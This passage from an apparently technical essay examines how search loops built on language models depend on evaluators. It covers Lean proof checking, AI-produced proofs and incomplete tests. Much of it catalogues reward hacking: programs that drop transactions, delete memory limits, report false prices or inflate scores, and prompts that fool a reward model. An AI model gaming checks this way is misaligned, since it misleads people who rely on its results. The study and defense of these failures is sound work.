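Across the tasks, the successful models made frequent small improvements, and producing more novel candidates did not predict success. The first finding is partly true by definition, because a run that often improves its best score will usually end with a high one.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good optimiser's edits with edits from a model that made similar first attempts but was worse at refining solutions. As that model's share of the edits grew, results on route planning and bin packing got steadily worse. The effect was weaker when the task was to improve prompts.

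This complicates the competence bound, because a developer who tests a model only on its first attempts can underestimate what it will achieve in a loop, and can even rank two models in the wrong order. The relevant skill is improving an existing solution, which a developer can test directly.

### Dividing the credit

The way people formulate the problem determines the best score any search can reach, and on the uncertainty inequality it mattered far more than the choice of search method. The model supplies the ideas, and on tasks that need few steps its independent samples are often nearly as good as evolved programs. Those samples are useful because a reliable evaluator can find the rare good program among thousands, many of which don't work at all. Even plain sampling can therefore take a system well beyond what its model can do unaided.

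Evolution adds most when a solution needs many improvements in sequence and the score shows each one. Consistent with this, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both produced worse results when their developers tested them without evolution. It is uncertain how often real problems are like this. The controlled tests cover few tasks, often the same ones across studies, and mostly use small or older models. A stronger model might write in one attempt what a weaker one reaches in ten edits, which would make evolution less useful. But it might also be better at refining solutions, making evolution more useful on harder problems.

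## Proof checkers: an evaluator that accepts no false proof

Software can check a complete mathematical proof with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one, whatever the theorem is about. If an exact evaluator were enough to remove the competence bound, we would expect that to happen first in mathematics.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. This small example proves that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number:

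```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  ring
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number $n$ there is a $k$ with $n + n = 2k$. The other two lines are *tactics*, instructions that each change what remains to be proved. The first tactic sets $k$ to $n$, which leaves the goal $n + n = 2n$. The second proves that goal by algebra.

Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier theorems. This check doesn't depend on the tactics or on who wrote them, so a proof that passes is as good as any other, even if it came from an unreliable model. A reader only has to check that the code adds no axioms and never uses "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap in a proof.

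The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

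Someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to run into such a bug, but a search loop is more likely to because it keeps whatever passes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a proof of its correctness. Mathematicians used this checker to confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. If several up-to-date checkers accept a proof, the chance that it is false is effectively zero.

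### No credit for half a proof

Lean does well on most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task, but it can't rank proofs. It rejects a proof that lacks a single step the same way it rejects nonsense.

Lean can run tactics one at a time and show what remains to be proved, so a program can drop an illegal step at once. But a legal step can be useless. In the example above, Lean would accept $n + 1$ as the value of $k$. The remaining goal would then be $n + n = 2(n + 1)$, which is false, so no further tactic could complete the proof.

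Dividing the theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it, gives a better signal. The kernel accepts each proved lemma on its own, and later attempts can build on it. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a large project that formalized Grigori Perelman's theorem about three-dimensional spaces in Lean this way. Mathematicians wrote a plan of the proof and explicit milestone statements. AI agents could then work on different milestones at the same time, and the mathematicians could see where the work was stuck and give advice.

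That project started from a known proof. On an open problem, nobody has a proof to follow, and the kernel can confirm that a lemma is true but not whether it helps solve the problem. Whoever chooses the lemmas therefore supplies a large part of the idea behind the proof.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, learns its own intermediate signal. It treats proving as a game and approaches it as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, approached chess and Go. The position is the goal that remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic.

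A neural network reads the goal, suggests tactics and estimates how close the goal is to a proof. Lean carries out each tactic and returns the new goal. If the tactic splits the problem into cases, Lean returns several goals, and AlphaProof must prove them all. The search mostly explores the branches that the network rates highly. A wrong estimate only wastes time, because the kernel still has to accept the finished proof.

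Training the network took far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, and the network learned from each success. Many translations must have changed the meaning of the original problem, but this did little harm, since the network could still train on a mistranslated problem and Lean could still check the answer.

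For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and learns from the ones it proves. This gets around the lack of partial credit because a proof of an easier variant may contain a step that the original needs. Easier versions of a task helped models trained by RLVR in much the same way.

AlphaProof attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, after people translated them into Lean. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two systems together reached silver-medal standard. Some solutions took up to three days of computing, while the contestants had two sessions of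 four and a half hours.

AlphaProof is the clearest case of a proof checker guiding a search, since Lean responds to every move. It is a less clean test of the competence bound because the network trains on the variants, so its weights have changed by the time it finds the proof.

### Proofs from general models in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, all from an internal general-purpose model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, some only for special cases. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

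OpenAI seems to have used Lean mostly at the end. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results at release, and OpenAI promised to add others as it obtained them. One paper, which proves that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with very little memory, first appeared without a Lean proof, and OpenAI added one within days. OpenAI must have judged the results without formal proofs in some other way, which was less reliable. It later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code.

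Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ on-off switches satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis says that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Both companies' models found algorithms that take

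$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and for large enough $n$ this is less than $2^{cn}$ however small $c$ is.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The paper's account of the discovery includes no role for Lean and no count of failed attempts. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The difference suggests that the model found the argument before it was formalized.

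The separation is plainer in OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture said that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An "exotic" sphere, which matches only continuously, is a counterexample. GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) that the lead paper and the Lean proof use different methods to show that such spheres exist. The lead paper's method had no Lean proof when Morrison (2026) wrote *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, so no finished formal proof can have guided it. GeekRadar does not report whether Lean helped the model find the other method. Morrison, whose earlier work the lead paper uses, has since divided the paper's argument into lemmas and invited people to work on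 them with their own AI systems.

Lean is best left until last because a model that had to formalise every idea would get through far fewer of them. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of a short proof about randomised algorithms. The proof uses a formula that a computer can so obviously evaluate quickly that his written version doesn't mention it, but proving this in Lean is very laborious. Formal proofs can also be enormous. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while compiling it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

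These results suggest that the bound can hold even where a program can check outcomes. The first version of Lean dates from 2013, so for more than a decade anyone could have run a loop that generated proofs and kept those that passed. The famous problems were solved only after much stronger models arrived. Checkers may have helped produce those models, through training on problems with checkable answers, but that is separate from what a scaffold can add to a fixed model.

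A run of many million tokens leaves room for search. Anthropic describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which a research version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands over a day and a half. The attempt produced a new lower bound but did not settle the hypothesis. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Systems like these generate and discard many candidates, but for most of the run something other than a proof checker has to decide which ideas to keep.

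### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. This mistake would do little damage, because the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If the author required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the checker would correctly accept a one-line proof. A loop would probably find that proof quickly, just as AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited inaccuracies in a numerical estimate.

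How easily a person can rule this out depends on how much code the statement needs. Go Check Yourself counted 327,902 lines in the Lean files for the exotic sphere result (*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof*, 2026). But the theorem's statement takes only a few lines, adapted from a statement of the conjecture already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. A reader who wants to know what the files prove can skip nearly all of the code. A badly chosen definition used only inside the proof cannot change what is proved, because the kernel accepts only a proof of the theorem as stated.

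The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, is much harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them missing from Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable here, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but a proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier.

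Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with code. In one, the paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, while the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

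A reader has to compare the statement with the paper. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic had AI models do this, and it kept the file with the statement short so that people could check it themselves. Both companies' Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. In November an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, published machine-checked proofs connecting the two kinds of machine. Claude agents wrote the proofs, and a few steps are still in prose.

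Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof may give no confidence in the written argument it came from. A model translating the argument can change it until Lean accepts the result, and they find that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate mathematical text in every case.

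This is a serious objection for someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods. It matters much less when a search loop is used to find out whether a theorem is true, because a person then needs to get only one statement right, and any proof of it will do. The impossibility result concerns arbitrary texts with all their ambiguities, and most single statements are far easier to make precise.

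### Whether the theorem is worth having

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important. The OpenAI results matter because the model worked on problems that mathematicians already considered important, so people supplied much of the judgement about what to prove.

An important theorem may still lack the practical use someone wanted from it. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version, so its refutation changes a large part of complexity theory. But Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the methods engineers already use for such problems.

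The formula for the running time shows why. Suppose the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For $n = 65{,}536$ switches, $\log n$ is 16 and $\log\log n$ is 4, so the exponent is $n \times 4/\sqrt{16} = n$, and the bound is no better than trying every setting. The exponent falls to $n/2$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$ switches. If the operator had wanted a faster program for real problems, the right evaluator would have been one that timed the program on typical cases.

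## Incomplete tests: when search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Most evaluators check only part of what their users want, and a search can exploit what they leave out. This happened on a database task that researchers use to compare evolutionary systems.

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect together. Transactions that need the same data have to wait for one another, so some orders finish much sooner than others. The task is to write a program that finds a fast order. The evaluator gives the program three workloads of 100 transactions each, measures the time $T$ that its schedules take, and computes a score of

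$$\frac{10^6}{1+T}.$$

When Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, but it scheduled only one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The best program that scheduled every transaction came from EvoX and scored 4,386. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. The omission in OpenEvolve's best program was harder to spot because the program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973, only 13% more than the best complete schedule.

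Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the trick of scheduling a single transaction. At that rate, one run would have a 1-in-20 chance of finding it and three runs about a 1-in-7 chance, so more searching made it more likely that the winning solution relied on the trick.

The exploit also spread, because an evolutionary loop gives its highest-scoring programs back to the model to edit. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Before Oved and colleagues audited the programs, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best from independent sampling. When they counted only programs that placed all 300 transactions, the ratio fell to 1.02.

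### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

An incomplete test also limits plain repeated sampling. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $t$ the share of right candidates that the evaluator accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then a fraction $tp$ of all candidates are right and accepted, and a fraction $f(1-p)$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

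$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so drawing more of them does not change the share of accepted candidates that are right. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, $t$ is 1 and $f$ is 1 in 1,000, that share is about 9%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a loop that submits one accepted candidate at random and fails if it has none. The loop succeeds with the probability above multiplied by the chance that it accepts anything at all, which is $1-(1-s)^N$ for $N$ samples, where $s = tp+f(1-p)$. The same example gives these figures:

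| Samples | Chance of success with an exact evaluator | Chance of success when $f$ is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 9.1% |

With 100 samples, the evaluator's flaw hardly matters, because the loop will probably not generate a wrong candidate that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the loss from false positives is at most $Nf$. A test that works well for a few attempts can therefore fail badly in a large search.

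For the ceiling to reach 90% in this example, the evaluator could accept at most about one wrong candidate in 90,000. In general, $f$ has to be much smaller than $p$, so harder problems need stricter tests.

This partly restores the competence bound. Extra samples can make up for a low $p$ when the evaluator is exact, but when it is inexact, a low $p$ also limits how reliable the final answer can be, however many samples the loop draws.

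Wrongly rejecting good candidates does less harm. If $f$ is zero, every accepted candidate is right, and a low $t$ only means that the loop needs more samples, so it is worthwhile to be strict. Many evaluators give a score, and the user sets the threshold for passing. Raising the threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. The ROC curve plots $t$ against $f$ for every threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this curve to analyse how resampling performs with an imperfect verifier.

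Suppose a stricter threshold in the example halves $t$ but cuts $f$ to 1 in 100,000. The share of accepted candidates that are right rises from 9% to 83%, but the loop draws about 17,000 candidates on average before it accepts one, instead of about 900.

### Weaker models and false positives

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for a range of language models on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and extended versions of both sets add many more. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the evaluator and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones.

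Models that were less accurate in a single attempt also had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For many of these weaker models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so resampling until a program passed could not match GPT-4o's accuracy, even with unlimited computing.

The false positives were mostly programs with ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another passed even though it failed on an empty list, because the tests didn't include one.

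Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should stop trying. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested this way. In many other settings it was below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all.

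Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the best number of attempts is so low. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, so a program that passes is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. The chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejected attempt and to 97% after two. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should therefore give up after two rejected attempts.

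These optimal numbers of attempts depend heavily on the assumed penalty for a wrong program. With no penalty, another attempt never hurts. Some models' false positives also increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would solve these tasks easily, so the figures are out of date. The formula for the ceiling still holds for harder tasks, but only if the loop has no way to choose among accepted candidates. Clustering gave AlphaCode a way to choose, and in effect served as a second evaluator.

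### Dropping good candidates too early

False rejections do much more harm when the evaluator scores unfinished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the coverage of stepwise search, in which a second model scores partial solutions, with that of repeated sampling on school and competition mathematics. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions.

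With a single finished solution, the guided search was often far ahead. On the school problems, one version led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the hardest competition problems, the guided search trailed by 24 or 38 points at 32 solutions, depending on the scoring model. It also used more computing, since it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

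Yu and colleagues examined the failed searches that used one kind of scoring model. In 77% to 89% of them, the search at some step produced partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, but the scoring model ranked them all too low to be kept. A wrong rejection in this kind of search loses every solution that could have been built from the rejected candidate, whereas in repeated sampling it loses only that candidate.

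The models are now old and had only 7 billion parameters, so guided search would probably fall behind at a different point today. It can fall behind with any scorer that makes mistakes on partial work, and Yu and colleagues found that this happened more on problems unlike those the scorer had trained on. Two simple ways of relying less on the scorer helped.

### Luck and overoptimisation

Random error can also make a graded score misleading, as it did when Gideoni and colleagues searched for agent designs. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. If 10,000 equally good candidates get scores with normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the candidates' true score. With a million candidates, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above.

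The curse makes a result disappointing, but the search can still be worthwhile. If candidates differ in true quality with variance $\sigma_q^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, both normally distributed, the real part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is on average a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

When the evaluator's errors and the candidates' true quality have equal variance, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average is real. The top scorer among 10,000 candidates scores about 5.4 standard deviations of quality above the average, but its true quality is only about 2.7 above. Searching more candidates still improves the top scorer's true quality, but by less than it raises the score. The same pattern appears in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where programs evolved by AlphaEvolve improved less on test data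 than on the score used in the search.

Errors that the search can exploit are worse than random ones, because a stronger search finds more extreme versions of them. The scheduling program's score was almost entirely error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this effect of stronger search with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An evaluator trained on examples is usually reliable for similar candidates, so a higher score means better quality as long as optimisation is light enough to stay among them. Strong optimisation produces unusual candidates, whose scores can be badly wrong.

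In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as they optimised harder against a reward model's score, true quality first rose with the score and then fell. Searching beyond that peak makes the result worse, whereas the ceiling on accepted candidates only stops it from improving.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that went wrong in this way. Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, and a reward model scored how unsafe each answer was. The prompts became so strange that the reward model began to score safe answers as unsafe, and the search kept those prompts as successes. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring each one separately was less prone to this error.

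### Exploits in systems research

Ordinary code can be exploited as easily as a reward model. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied evolutionary search to ten problems in computer systems and met several exploits:

| Task | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Spread the parts of a language model ("experts") evenly over many chips | Gave zero weight to 97% of the experts |
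| Place models on chips with limited memory | Deleted the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on |
| Send data cheaply between data centres | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
| Improve a team of AI agents | Skipped a stage of the evaluation |

Cheng and colleagues chose this field partly because they consider its results easy to verify. For example, they write that it is straightforward to check whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. The transaction task in the audit comes from the same group's benchmark, and its evaluator lacked almost the same check. The group's own scheduling results don't appear to depend on the flaw, since their best average score was 4,239 and a complete schedule can score that much. Still, the absence of an easily written check can be hard to notice until a search exploits it.

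An exploit can also leave the search without a good solution. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to find rules for saving memory in language models. A model stores data about every token of its prompt, and a rule decides which entries to delete. In one set of experiments, two runs reached a score of 95.6, the same as with nothing deleted. Both programs were missing a few characters of the code that selected which entries to keep, so they kept all of them. After the researchers restored the missing code, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0 in a test that deleted 88% of the entries, compared with 84.6 for the best rule that had not used an exploit.

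By round 1,073, a later run of 1,500 rounds had found a legitimate rule, which scored about 90.5 on a slightly easier test. By round 1,264, a program that again kept everything had the top score, about 96, and the search discarded the legitimate rule. The researchers recovered it only by going back through the records.

### Writing stronger tests

The most direct defence is to add the missing check. Cheng and colleagues required every expert to have at least one copy. Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator compare the number of entries kept with the number allowed.

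The formula for the ceiling shows how much a second test can help. In the earlier example, if the second test catches 99 of every 100 wrong candidates that pass the first, and never rejects a right one, the share of accepted candidates that are right rises from 9% to 91%. But the second test must catch errors that the first misses. Running the same test again on the same inputs adds nothing, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated calls to a verifier are not independent even when the verifier has some randomness.

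More varied test cases help in the same way. On a problem about running jobs on cheap cloud computers that can become unavailable at any moment, Cheng and colleagues tested candidates on only one pattern of availability. The resulting programs did worse on new patterns, and testing on varied ones reduced the problem. The amount of detail in the feedback also mattered. Giving the model a program's five worst cases led to savings of 13.0%, compared with 7.7% when it received only the total. A full breakdown of every case gave 10.2%, perhaps because the programs fitted those cases too closely.

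Tests that people write in advance are unlikely to cover everything. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's users still commonly encounter exploits after an AI critic has checked their evaluator for known weaknesses.

### Limiting what the search can change

Some exploits become impossible if the model can't edit the code that enforces the rules. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only edit marked parts. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear. The model could delete the memory limit, for example, only because it could rewrite the whole file. But tighter limits on editing shrink the search space, which hurt AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

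Software has to enforce the limits. Poudel and colleagues had marked the code that selects entries as off limits, but the version of OpenEvolve they used accepted edits outside the permitted area, and its standard prompt did not mention that area. The winning program from the long run described above contained a rewritten version of the off-limits code. Poudel and colleagues propose that the scaffold reject such edits automatically.

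*Evo-Bench* (2026) goes further by keeping the evaluator on a separate system. An AI agent improves the scaffold around another model. The agent may read the expected answers to practice tasks, which it needs to diagnose failures, but it can write only to its own workspace. It cannot access the code that scores results and counts attempts.

Separation stops a candidate from tampering with the evaluator, but it can't add a check that the evaluator lacks. The scheduling program didn't tamper with the evaluator; it returned a short schedule, and the evaluator accepted it.

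### A second model that inspects candidates

A language model can read a program and judge whether it really does the task, which may catch exploits that nobody foresaw. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on circle packing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini inspected the programs, and the scaffold did not build on any that the model flagged.

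The inspector flagged 7.8% of the programs that the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none that GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote. In runs without an inspector, the stronger model's programs scored above 10 billion on a problem whose best known answer is about 2.636.

Stroebl and colleagues had found that weaker models get more wrong programs past a test. The two results probably concern different kinds of error. When an independently sampled wrong program passes an incomplete test, it usually does so by accident, and weaker models make more mistakes. Scoring 10 billion takes some skill, and Ishibashi and colleagues used agents that could read source files and run the evaluation themselves. A stronger model may therefore be able to reach higher scores honestly and also be better at finding exploits. But the evidence for the second effect is thin, because it comes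 from one task, two models and two runs per setting. Smaller models can exploit evaluators too. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains models to do machine-learning engineering, mainly the smaller models shuffled a sample answer file and submitted it. The researchers had another model inspect each program before it ran and penalise such tricks.

Inspection did not lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues credit it with improving the stronger model's search, but their results show the same best valid score, 2.63599, with and without it. They found the best valid packing in the runs without an inspector by discarding every score above 3. The weaker model produced no exploits to catch, and its runs with inspection did slightly worse, probably because inspection used up part of the budget. An inspector would be more useful on a task like transaction scheduling, where OpenEvolve's exploit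 produced a plausible score.

### Re-running the winners

People running a search can also keep some checks out of the loop and apply them only to programs that would otherwise become the new best. In the scheduling audit, Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. On the task of serving requests to language models, the records already showed how many requests each program had answered. In 22 of 120 runs, the highest-scoring program had not answered enough of them, and the evaluator accepted programs that answered as few as 2%.

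A re-run helps only if it checks something new. On the task of sending data between data centres, some programs delivered all the data but gave the evaluator false prices for the network links. Running them again produced the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught these programs by comparing their network data with the real network. The two mathematical tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, had no such failures in 120 runs each, because their evaluators checked the finished arrangement directly.

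Running these checks at the end prevents a false claim, but by then programs using the exploit may have filled the population. In three of the scheduling runs, they had left no valid program near the top. Checks during the run keep exploits out of later prompts, but any check that decides which programs survive becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can then find its weaknesses too. Stroebl and colleagues could measure false positives only because they had kept the extended tests separate. If they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every false positive would have counted as a success.

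## Language models as judges of their own answers

Many tasks have no test suite or proof checker. A loop can still run on them if the model judges its own answers. Since no outside evaluator adds knowledge of the task, any improvement over a single attempt must come from the model and how the scaffold uses it.

### The generator-verifier gap

Self-judging helps only if a model can tell right answers from wrong ones better than it can produce right ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers, $g$ the judge, and $J(f)$ the average score of $f$'s answers. The judge gives each answer a weight, and $f[w_g]$ stands for $f$'s answers after this reweighting. The gap is

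$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap on a question is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and its accepted answers are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. A judge that accepts at random has a gap of zero. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

The gap should be large for Sudoku, Wei's example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. It should be smaller for factual questions, because a model relies on the same memory to answer and to check. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and then approve that answer.

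Song and colleagues' results for the Qwen-2 models partly fit this picture. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. On 4×4 sudoku grids, self-judging raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, but the three smaller models gained nothing. A program can easily check a grid, but these models apparently couldn't do so reliably. A task can therefore have Wei's asymmetry of verification even if a given model has no gap on it.

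Newer models do recognise some facts more reliably than they recall them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Their training experiments suggest a reason, since models learned to recognise a new fact before they could state it. Longer reasoning did not close this gap.

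This doesn't overturn the earlier result on trivia, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model would probably detect fewer of its own wrong answers, because it already rates them as plausible.

### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) report some of the best-known negative results in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each, whose answers an ordinary program can check. The Game of 24 asks for a way to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network so that connected points have different colours. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the actions and objects renamed to obscure their meaning.

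GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. The loop stopped when GPT-4 accepted an answer or after 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as judge with an exact checking program. In a third version, they also removed the criticism and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

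| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Exact checker that reports one error | Exact checker, up to 25 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-judging made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with such a judge throws away correct answers and often ends on a later, wrong one. GPT-4 accepted a larger share of wrong colourings (6.5%) than of correct ones (4.2%), so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong.

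With the exact checker, most of the gain came from making many guesses. Detailed criticism clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where naming an error instead of just marking the plan wrong raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

### Kambhampati's external critics

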